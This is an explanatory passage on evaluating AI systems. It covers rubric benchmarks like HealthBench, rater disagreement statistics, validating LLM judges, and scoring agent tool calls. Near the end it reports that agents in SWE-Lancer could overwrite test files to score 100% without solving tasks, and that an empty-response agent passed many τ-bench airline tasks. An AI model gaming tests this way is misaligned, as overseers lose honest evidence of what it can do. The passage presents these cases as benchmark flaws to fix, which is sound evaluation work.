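The best-known large rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its 5,000 health conversations, many of them written by models, span 49 languages and 26 medical specialties, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the conversations, with a median of 11 each. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do.

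An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The score for one reply is

s = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ max(wⱼ, 0)

where wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the most points a reply could earn. A single reply can score below zero, but the benchmark averages over all conversations and limits the final result to between 0 and 1.

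*HealthBench*, one of the ready-to-run tests in the public collection Inspect Evals, illustrates the method with a woman who is afraid of starting insulin. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why patients need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her care team about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A reply that earns all 22 points scores 1. If it also invents clinical information, it scores 14/22, or 0.64. That is still higher than the 12/22, or 0.55, for a reply that invents nothing but covers only the reason for insulin and the monitoring, because points earned on other criteria can offset the penalty. HR's rubric for the leave assistant avoids this by failing any reply that breaks a prohibition.

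HealthBench also has 34 *consensus criteria*, which cover important behaviours that physicians broadly agreed on. OpenAI had physicians check whether replies met these criteria, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases and agreed on the other 77.5%. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Disagreement may well be higher over the thousands of criteria that each apply to only one conversation.

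The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians don't explain the splits. The criterion accounted for 15.8%. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but on only 13.4% where medicine itself had no clear answer, about the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Test writers could therefore reduce disagreement by adding missing details, such as a patient's age or current medication. The effect would be limited, since these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

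### What the successors changed

HealthBench's successors changed both the test material and how scores are calculated. Physicians wrote the conversations for OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, such as documentation and research. Physicians also reviewed the examples in several rounds, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*.

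HealthBench Professional also adjusts for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. With s as the original score and ℓ as the reply's length in characters, the adjusted score is

s − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2000)

Every extra thousand characters lowers the score by about 2.9 points out of 100, which can reverse a ranking. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the length adjustment and trailed it by 57.8 to 59.1 afterwards.

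*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, gives each of its 2,500 cases 30 unweighted yes/no criteria. A reply that meets fewer than ten criteria scores zero. Meeting ten earns 1/21 of the maximum score, and each further criterion adds another 1/21. The threshold is based on physicians' answers to 285 of the cases, which met an average of 10.19 criteria. Eleven leading models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of criteria, but their thresholded scores were only 17.8% to 32.9%. These figures are low partly because the researchers had removed cases on which three earlier models did well.

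The threshold prevents a reply from getting credit for only a few scattered facts, but it counts all criteria equally. A reply could therefore meet ten minor criteria, omit the most important warning and still get credit. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. Their method is also slow, since each case took 8 to 16 hours of a physician's time to write and another 2 to 4 to review.

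Other benchmarks give no partial credit. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint. Anthropic recommends partial credit, arguing that a support agent that verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit lets developers see progress, but a company deciding whether to release the agent needs to know how often the refund goes through.

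### Would another expert's rubric give the same ranking?

The cleanest test would be to have several experts independently write rubrics for the same questions and compare how a set of systems ranks under each expert's rubrics. Recent studies come close to doing this.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had a model write three rubrics for each coding task. Overall, the three sets separated good code changes from bad ones about equally well, scoring 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But switching to another rubric moved an individual code change's score about four times as much as regrading with the same rubric did.

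Clear differences between systems seem to survive a change of rubric. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) tried sixteen rubrics for ranking search systems, in combination with five prompts. No rubric that still measured relevance reversed any of the 76 pairs of systems that the original rubric had clearly separated. The few reversals came from rubrics designed to fail, mostly from one with only easy criteria. Rankings of closely matched systems are less secure. *Whose Gold?* (2026) kept the rubric but replaced expert graders with crowd workers, and estimated that two models less than about 4.3 percentage points apart had at least a 5% chance of switching order.

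Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, compared physicians' rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions with models' rubrics for the same questions. In a method resembling a metamorphic test, they had a model make small edits to a reply until it failed every criterion in one rubric, then scored it on the other. The score on the other rubric also fell substantially. Editing replies to pass every criterion in one rubric hardly raised their scores on the other. Passing all of Claude Opus 5's criteria slightly raised scores on the physicians' rubric, and passing all of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's criteria did not raise them.

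The experiment used replies from one model, scored by an LLM judge. If the result holds more widely, a team can use a rubric of uncertain quality to detect when replies get worse. A rising score would be much weaker evidence that another expert would see an improvement.

### Rewarding what is easy to list

Critics argue that rubrics favour whatever is easy to list. It is easier to write a criterion for whether a reply offers to file a leave request than for whether the assistant seems to have noticed that the employee is exhausted. In HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 8% concern communication quality.

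Physicians' own results lend the criticism some support. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who answered HealthBench questions without AI scored 0.13, while OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 0.49. The physicians in Zheng and colleagues' study met only a third of the criteria other physicians had written. These scores could mean that busy doctors leave out things patients need to know, or that a physician asked to list everything a good answer might contain produces a longer list than any good answer would satisfy.

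The problem gets worse when developers train a model to score well. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model whose failures on HealthBench were mostly omissions, so its developers trained it to include the missing points. Its score on HealthBench Professional rose from 0.503 to 0.601, but fell by 0.252 on the subset of cases that had got worse. The developers discarded that version, which they might have kept if they had looked only at the average. A second attempt with cleaner training examples scored 0.634.

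Defenders of rubrics can point to several remedies. Adjusting scores for length removes some of the reward for padding, though it penalises a needed warning as much as a useless paragraph. Prohibitions penalise content that a reply should have left out, and pairwise comparison can pick up qualities that nobody listed. Reading the graded transcripts also helps. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to help book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The test marked this as a failure because its designers hadn't thought of it. In *From Relevance to Utility*, the model's judgments matched people's less often without a rubric, which is a reason not to drop rubrics altogether.

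These remedies don't address why the list itself should be trusted. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for not requiring its physicians to explain why one criterion was worth more than another, and it derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, argue that guidelines and expert opinion are themselves substitutes for evidence about what happened to patients, and that developers should test medical AI against real treatment outcomes. For the exhausted employee, the equivalent would be to find out whether she got her two weeks off.

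## Collecting reference labels and scoring accuracy when experts disagree

Once HR has a rubric, its specialists can apply it to a batch of replies, and their verdicts can serve as reference labels in later tests. Suppose the company wants an automatic checker that holds back unacceptable replies from the leave assistant. To test the checker, HR collects 100 replies, has five specialists mark each acceptable or unacceptable, and treats the majority verdict as ground truth. The checker marks the same replies and matches the majority on 93 of them, so its dataset accuracy is 93%.

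That figure depends first on which replies HR collected. A batch from December would be full of questions about carry-over and might contain nothing about bereavement. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks in their review took all their test items from whatever data was easiest to get, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. They give the example of exams that forbid calculators and so use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on those exams and still fail on larger numbers.

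### Reading an accuracy of 93%

The figure also depends on how often the specialists agreed. Suppose they were unanimous on 60 replies, split 4 to 1 on 25, and split 3 to 2 on 15. In a 4–1 split, six of the ten pairs of specialists agree, and in a 3–2 split only four do.

| Split | Replies | Two random specialists agree | A random specialist matches the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 60 | 100% | 100% |
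| 4 to 1 | 25 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 15 | 40% | 60% |
| All replies | 100 | 81% | 89% |

The checker's 93%, compared with a typical specialist's 89%, isn't enough to show that it judges replies better than the specialists do. With only 100 replies, sampling error alone puts the checker's true rate anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Matching the majority also measures how typical a verdict is, which isn't quite the same as how good it is. A specialist who is the only one to notice that a reply quotes last year's handbook loses a point for it, while a checker that has learned to predict the usual opinion does not.

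The majority verdict depends on who was on the panel. If the splits reflect the views of HR specialists in general, a second panel of five would reverse about one in three of the 3–2 verdicts and one in seventeen of the 4–1 verdicts. The two panels would agree on about 94 replies, so the checker agrees with the first panel roughly as often as a second panel would.

Real panels can do much worse on hard items. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten well-known test sets were wrong. When Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker repeated that study's labelling of especially difficult items, the majority votes of five people had zero reliability in three of the experiments, meaning that the "ground truth" they produced was statistically random.

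The checker's accuracy is 93% wherever its seven errors fall, but their location also matters. If all seven are on replies that split the panel 3 to 2, two of the five specialists would defend each of those verdicts, whereas none would if all seven are on unanimous replies.

### Correcting for chance

Two specialists who each pass most replies will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Let pₒ be the observed agreement between two raters, and pₑ the agreement they would reach if each kept the same overall pass rate but handed out verdicts at random. Then

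κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the specialists each pass half of all replies, the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and their 81% agreement gives a kappa of 0.62. If they each pass 80% of replies, pₑ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same 81% gives a kappa of only 0.41.

*Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to panels of any size. It also copes with missing verdicts, and with rating scales on which confusing a 4 with a 5 matters less than confusing a 1 with a 5. The formula is

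α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the panel that passes 80% of replies, Dₒ is 0.19 and Dₑ is about 0.32, so alpha is also 0.41.

High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are good. Five specialists who all trained on an outdated handbook could agree perfectly on wrong verdicts. *Annotation, disagreement, and consensus* (2024) summarises 2014 work in which Passonneau and Carpenter concluded that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high-quality set of labels.

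Employers can also produce agreement by penalising dissent. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and describes crowd workers who risk losing pay if they depart from the client's instructions. It also warns against asking people to confirm labels that a model has already suggested, since the suggestion anchors them. Raters may then agree mainly because they all saw the same suggestion.

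### Finding out why raters disagree

HR can't tell from an alpha of 0.41 whether its specialists were careless, had vague instructions, or really disagree. A few fairly cheap checks can help:

- HR can slip twenty replies back into the queue two weeks later. If a specialist contradicts her own earlier verdicts nearly as often as she contradicts her colleagues, most of her disagreement is probably noise.
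- HR can look for the criterion that split the panel, clarify its wording, and have specialists judge new replies of the same kind. If agreement rises, the wording was at least part of the problem.
- For the splits that remain, specialists can explain their verdicts to one another. Slips and misreadings should mostly disappear. A difference over what "immediate family" ought to cover probably won't.

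The second check can mislead because an arbitrary rule also raises agreement. The third can mislead if a junior specialist defers to her manager, so it is safer to have everyone write down their reasons before the discussion. *Annotation, disagreement, and consensus* recommends a 2018 study by Schaekermann and colleagues on which disagreements crowd workers could and couldn't resolve by deliberating.

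*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model that splits the variation in labels into several sources, including the difficulty of the item, the bias of the individual rater and situational noise. The model comes with a diagnostic for whether one shared truth describes a task better than truths that differ between people.

Without such checks, teams tend to treat a rater who disagrees with the others as mistaken. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites research in which practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from failures to follow instructions. It points out that a rater far from the average may belong to the affected community and know more about the context than the other raters. Munir and colleagues describe a study of tweets from vulnerable people in Chicago, in which community members marked more posts as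 aggressive than student labellers did. A majority vote on a panel made up mostly of students would have discarded the community members' view, whichever group was right.

### Keeping the disagreement in the score

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that projects which try to minimise differences between labellers assume a ground truth that may not exist. Aroyo and Welty had already proposed in 2013, before there were language model products, that labels should record disagreement because many tasks have no objective ground truth (recounted in Dorner and Hardt, 2024, *Don't Label Twice*).

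The simplest way to do this is to keep all five verdicts. HR could then calculate how often the checker would agree with a specialist picked at random for each reply. A checker that always sided with the majority would score 89%, the maximum. The two checkers had the same accuracy against majority labels, but the one whose seven errors all fell on 3–2 splits would score 87.6%, while the one that made seven errors on unanimous replies would score 82.0%.

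If the checker reports a probability, HR can compare it directly with the share of specialists who passed the reply. If three of the five passed it, a checker that puts the chance of "acceptable" at 0.60 has no error, while one that puts it at 0.95 has a squared error of 0.35², or about 0.12. This penalises high confidence on disputed replies, which is useful if HR wants the checker to pass doubtful cases to a person. But five verdicts give only a rough estimate of the share. If 60% of all specialists would pass a reply, a random panel of five splits 3 to 2 in favour only about a third of the time.

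HR can also report results by group. Perhaps three of the specialists work at head office and two at a warehouse, and every 3–2 split sets the same three against the same two. The majority label on those 15 replies is then simply head office's opinion. Scoring the checker separately against each group's verdicts would show this. (Differences between groups of raters matter particularly for safety ratings.)

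When both verdicts are defensible, HR can label the reply with both and accept either, as with the valid response set. But the grandmother question still needs a single rule.

### More replies or more raters?

Specialists have limited time. The 500 verdicts in the example could have covered 500 replies once each. Dorner and Hardt proved that a single label per item is best for choosing the better of two classifiers (systems that sort items into categories), if the budget is large enough and some other conditions hold.

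A simple case shows why. Suppose each specialist is right about 80% of replies, and two checkers have true accuracies of 90% and 80%. Assume also that everyone's errors are independent. Measured against one specialist's verdicts, the better checker scores

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

and the worse one scores 68%. The true gap of ten points has shrunk to six. In general, if labels are right with probability q and the true gap is ε, the expected measured gap is (2q − 1)ε.

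A majority of three specialists is right 89.6% of the time, which widens the measured gap to 7.9 points. Taking a majority of three therefore makes the gap 1.32 times as large, and Dorner and Hardt's formula shows that the factor can never exceed 1.5:

(2M₃ − 1) / (2q − 1) = 1 + 2q(1 − q) ≤ 1.5

Here M₃ is the probability that the majority of three is right. Using the same number of verdicts to cover three times as many replies cuts the random error by a factor of √3, about 1.73, which helps more than cleaner labels do. This comparison gives only the intuition. The full theorem needs heavier mathematics and covers any odd number of labels per item. It applies to sufficiently large budgets, but a numerical search over nearly five billion settings also found that one label per item was consistently best.

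The measured scores of 74% and 68% are far too low, yet they put the checkers in the right order. Moritz Hardt argues more broadly that benchmarks are better at ranking systems than at measuring them. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he points to ImageNet, the image-labelling benchmark that drove much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s. Models' accuracy figures on ImageNet did not carry over to other datasets, but their ranking held up on many of them, including one that researchers filled with noisy web images to make it as different as possible. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* offers some support for this. It warns that wrong labels can destabilise benchmarks, but correcting them left its overall ranking of models unchanged.

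This is reassuring for a team choosing between two checkers, but less so for one deciding whether either is good enough to release, because that decision depends on the actual error rate. Dorner and Hardt also assume that everyone accepts the majority view of the whole population of raters as the correct label, which is the point in dispute over the grandmother. Their result can also fail if the label errors favour the worse checker. If tired specialists and the worse checker both approve long, polite replies too readily, labelling more replies in the same way would only make HR more confident in the wrong choice.

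Hardt doesn't think model rankings on today's multi-task benchmarks are as stable as those on older benchmarks. Adding weak models to a multi-task benchmark can change the order of the leading models, and a worse model may rank higher because it was trained on more material similar to the test. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* reported that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

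Other studies seem to disagree about how many raters to use. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible on a fixed budget.

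Whether to collect more items or more raters per item depends largely on the goal. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated thousands of combinations of the two, using datasets of subjective judgements such as whether a comment is toxic. Extra items helped more than extra raters when the goal was only to check whether a model matched the majority. Capturing the range of opinion required more raters per item, often more than ten, whereas most researchers use between one and five. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

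Even these numbers may be too low, because raters have habits that carry over from one item to the next. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took this into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for one dataset of toxic comments.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

The company's checker would probably be an LLM judge, which is a language model used to evaluate answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the main forms, including judges that pick the better of two answers and judges that score a single answer. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring single answers takes fewer judgments when there are many systems, but it may miss small differences, and the scores are likely to shift when a team switches to another judge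 model.

Teams usually check a model judge by having it and some people rate the same outputs, then comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), 2023 research found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed. The same paper describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but only three groups of scores (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10) matched real differences in human ratings. The paper's own project therefore used a scale of 0, 1 and 2.

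LLM judges can also give inconsistent ratings across repeated runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier found this in *Rating Roulette*, where the ratings were almost arbitrary in the worst case. Such errors now affect more than test reports, because developers also use judges' verdicts to filter synthetic training data and to supply the rewards from which models learn (*Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2026).

If a team knows a judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Suppose the checker passes 95% of acceptable replies but also 40% of unacceptable ones, and overall it passes 84%. The true share of acceptable replies is then

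(0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 80%

If the assistant improved until 90% of its replies were acceptable, the checker's pass rate would rise only to 89.5%, reflecting little more than half of the improvement. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these error rates in a more elaborate estimate. According to the paper, most existing evaluations either treat the judge's output as ground truth or rely on rough fixes, such as combining several prompts.

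The correction still needs human labels to measure how often the judge is wrong, and Hardt's essay describes a limit on how many it can save. When the system under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels. If HR can afford 200 specialist verdicts, adding the judge would be like having at most 400, which is useful but far fewer than the thousands of free labels the judge appears to provide.

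### The GDPval grader

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, is a good example of checking a judge on demanding work. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because one model occasionally referred to itself by name.

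OpenAI also trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons. Each verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For a human verdict H and an automated verdict A, agreement is

1 − |H − A|

On this measure, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as within 5% of the experts' agreement with one another, but this understates the gap. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, because it would never be more than half a point from the expert's score. The experts exceed that 50% by 20.8 percentage points and the automated grader by 15.7, about a quarter less.

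The grader was based on GPT-5, and its agreement with experts was below the average for the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. The grader is therefore least reliable in the comparisons that developers of strong models most want to make. OpenAI still recommends expert grading, and its grader could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks.

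Expert grading is hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, used experts to grade the answers and acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. Adding newer models later is also impractical without repeating the whole study, because the original experts are no longer available.

### When several verdicts are defensible

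All these checks assume that a judge is good if it gives the same verdict people gave. This assumption can be badly wrong when people could reasonably have given a different verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater considers more than one rating correct but the form allows only one.

Suppose specialists judge 100 replies, and only one verdict is defensible for 60 of them. For the other 40, the specialists consider both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" reasonable, but choose "acceptable" when forced to pick one. Judge A gives the same verdicts as the specialists on the 60 clear replies and also rates both verdicts as reasonable on the other 40, but chooses "unacceptable" when forced to pick, so it agrees with them on only 60 replies. Judge B chooses "acceptable" for all 40 ambiguous replies but gets ten of the clear ones wrong,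 so it agrees on 90. A team that picks the judge with the higher agreement will choose B, even though B got ten clear replies wrong and A got none wrong.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the later version of their paper on letting raters select every reasonable option, Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which sets of ratings raters consider reasonable unless the instructions remove the indeterminacy. Infinitely many patterns of opinion would produce the same forced choices, so collecting more forced choices doesn't help.

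They then tested how much this matters in practice, using nine commercial models and eleven rating tasks covering qualities such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. Each model rated every item ten times when it had to choose one rating and ten times when it could select several. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. On one fluency task, when a model had picked the negative rating, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models.

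Guerdan and colleagues used the usual agreement measures to pick a judge, then tested it on deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs had some property. The chosen judge performed as much as 31% worse than one selected using sets of reasonable ratings. On the fluency task, selecting by one common measure led to a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent outputs was off by an additional 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. But on one task about whether one sentence follows from another, the judge picked in the usual way was also the best at the job itself.

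The experiment's main weakness is that nobody asked the human raters for their sets of reasonable ratings. The existing datasets held only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the sets under a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved. The 31% is the worst case across those assumptions. But the theorem doesn't depend on the simulation, and Judge A's problem would arise with any model, however capable.

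The recommended fix is to add a "maybe" option to the form, or a "tie" option for comparisons, and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A team that already has a large set of forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In the experiments, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as having the full set of reasonable answers for every item. HR could do this in an afternoon or two, though specialists would have to think harder about each reply. The method covers only ratings with a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply directly to a judge that scores factual accuracy from 1 to 100.

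### Accuracy at what?

A benchmark with careful labels and a well-checked judge can still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues looked for this problem in 445 published benchmark papers. Twenty-nine experts answered a list of questions about each paper, including how it defined the ability it tested, where its items came from and what its results could support. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

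These percentages also come from human labels. When two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524. For a question with two options, that means they agreed about 76% of the time, less often than the HR specialists did. Their disagreement is understandable, since whether a definition is "contested" is itself open to dispute. The finding that most benchmarks lack statistical testing is reliable, but differences of a few percentage points between categories may not be.

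Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They think it tests school mathematics fairly well, but its creators also presented it as a test of informal reasoning. To answer correctly, a model must read the problem, reason about it and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer may come from a failure at any of the three. Models also did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. The score can therefore be a poor measure of reasoning even when every label is correct.

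One way to check is to compare several measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (*convergent validity*) and correlate less strongly with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). HR could apply this to several versions of its assistant. When specialists pass more of a version's replies, fewer employees should ask HR the same question again. If the pass rate instead correlates mainly with reply length, the specialists are probably rewarding length, even if they agree with one another.

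## Scoring tool selection and agent actions

When the leave assistant files a request, it changes a record in the HR system, so HR can check what it did as well as what it wrote. The assistant acts by calling *tools*, functions developers have made available to it. Each call consists of a tool's name and usually some arguments, such as a start date. Because calls have a fixed format, code can compare them with the ones a tester expected and produce a *tool-selection score*. The *trajectory* is the full record of the assistant's messages, calls and results on one task.

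### One request, several scores

Suppose an employee has five carried-over days and asks the assistant to book three of them, from Monday 8 to Wednesday 10 March. A tester expects three calls:

1. `search_handbook(topic="carry-over")`
2. `get_balance(employee=214)`
3. `file_request(employee=214, start="8 March", end="10 March")`

Agent A makes only the third call. The filing tool checks the balance itself and rejects any request that exceeds it, so A doesn't need to look it up first. The request goes through, and A tells her which days she has off. Agent B makes all three calls as expected, then tells her she can take her other two days any time before the end of May. The deadline is 31 March, so if she trusts B she will lose them.

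The simplest method compares the names of the tools the agent called with the names the tester expected. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) uses an F1 score for this kind of comparison. An agent that makes only one of three expected calls, and no others, has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 score of 0.5. The paper also counts calls to tools that don't exist and calls with malformed arguments. Those counts don't depend on a list of expected calls, so they can't penalise an agent for taking a valid shortcut.

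A stricter method compares the arguments as well as the tool names, so it catches errors such as an agent filing for April instead of March. This works well for dates and employee numbers but badly for free text, such as a "reason" field in which one agent writes "holiday" and another "annual leave".

Testers can also compare the whole sequence. An exact match requires the same calls in the same order. A less strict version finds the longest series of calls that appears in both sequences in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the longer sequence. A scores 1/3. An agent that made all three calls but looked up the balance before the handbook would score 2/3, although the order of those two steps makes no difference.

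Other tests score the result rather than the steps that led to it. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, agents handle customer service for an imaginary shop and airline. To succeed, an agent must leave the database identical to a single correct version and include certain strings of text in its replies (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). A and B would both pass the database check. Requiring the string "31 March" would catch B's mistake but would also fail A, which never mentioned the deadline.

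An LLM judge can read the whole trajectory, including the messages. It can accept A's shortcut, and it can catch B's mistake if it compares the reply with the handbook passage B fetched. But it has the usual problems of LLM judges.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool names (F1) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Expected calls made with the right arguments | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Exact sequence | Fail | Pass |
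| Longest shared sequence | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Final database state | Pass | Pass |
| LLM judge | Pass, if it accepts the shortcut | Fail, if it checks the deadline |
| What the employee gets | Three days off | Three days off, and probably two days lost |

Every score that relies on the expected calls puts B ahead of A, which is the wrong way round for the employee.

### Many good paths

The tester could add A's path to the list of acceptable ones, but the list would soon become unmanageable. *GISAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on mapping tasks, notes that valid trajectories can differ in the order of independent steps and in the choice between interchangeable operations. It leaves for future work how to define which trajectories are equivalent. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) compares each step with one expected chain of tools and acknowledges that this may penalise valid alternatives.

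Shortcuts like A's are common enough that researchers build them deliberately. In *CIPO*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) combine frequent series of calls, such as finding a file and then reading it, into single tools. They compared these tools with separate steps at various points in agents' work. The combined tool was better in 37% of cases, separate steps were better in 21%, and the rest were about equal. A tester who always requires the same approach will therefore sometimes require the worse one.

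Anthropic found that tests requiring tool calls in a particular order were too brittle, and it usually prefers to grade what the agent produced. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks.

Tool scores are still useful because, like other code-based checks, they are cheap to run and repeatable, and they help developers find faults. If a leave request is missing from the HR system, the trajectory shows whether the assistant never called the filing tool, called it with the wrong dates or called a similar tool by mistake. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) found that agents confused similar tools, passed wrong parameters and made redundant calls.

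Checking only the final result would miss the redundant calls. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that book rides, notes that a success rate counts all successful trajectories equally, however many unnecessary steps they contain. One agent guessed wrong destinations five times before using the destination it already had.

Tool scores may also rank agents correctly. In *GISAgentBench*, agents that performed more of the required operations generally solved more tasks (correlation 0.99). But agents covered 68% to 83% of the required operations while solving only 12% to 33% of the tasks. One reason for such gaps is that errors compound. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, independently, gets all ten right only 35% of the time. A product with a tool score of 80% could therefore fail most of its users. The benchmark also defines success as an exactly correct output,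 so the correlation doesn't show that either score tracks what users experience.

Some rules about how an agent reaches a result matter whatever the result is. HR's rubric prohibits filing a request before the employee has confirmed the dates, and code can check this from the order of the two events. *ToolChoiceConfusion* similarly counts premature actions, such as sending or deleting something too early. Checking trajectories for a few forbidden actions seems better than requiring a full sequence, because it leaves the agent free to choose how to complete the task.

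A test of tool selection also needs cases where the agent should not use the tool. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, it included questions the model should look up and questions it should answer from memory. If the test had included only the first kind, a model that searched for everything would have looked perfect.

### Passing by doing nothing

Checking the final state avoids penalising A, but it can't distinguish a correct refusal from no reply. If an employee asks to carry over eight days, the assistant should refuse and leave her record unchanged, but an assistant that never replies also leaves it unchanged.

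*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty responses passed every task in which the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. This flaw is much smaller in the retail tasks, only 6% of which are impossible.

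Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability under test. *Outcome validity* means that a pass shows the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven had problems with task validity and seven had problems with outcome validity. Some errors inflated scores and others lowered them. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. In part of OSWorld, a test of computer use, websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

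For checks on the final state, they recommend three precautions:

- Accept every state that a successful agent could reach.
- Check records that should stay the same as well as those that should change. For the leave assistant, this would catch a request filed under a colleague's name.
- Make the expected state complex enough that a trivial change is unlikely to match it.

It would also be sensible to run an agent that does nothing and publish its score next to the others. This takes very little work and shows readers how much of a 40% success rate requires any ability.

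### An audit of four benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the official verdicts of four benchmarks with those of three experts, who read the agents' trajectories and decided whether each agent had achieved what the user wanted. Two of the benchmarks were τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The other two use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools.

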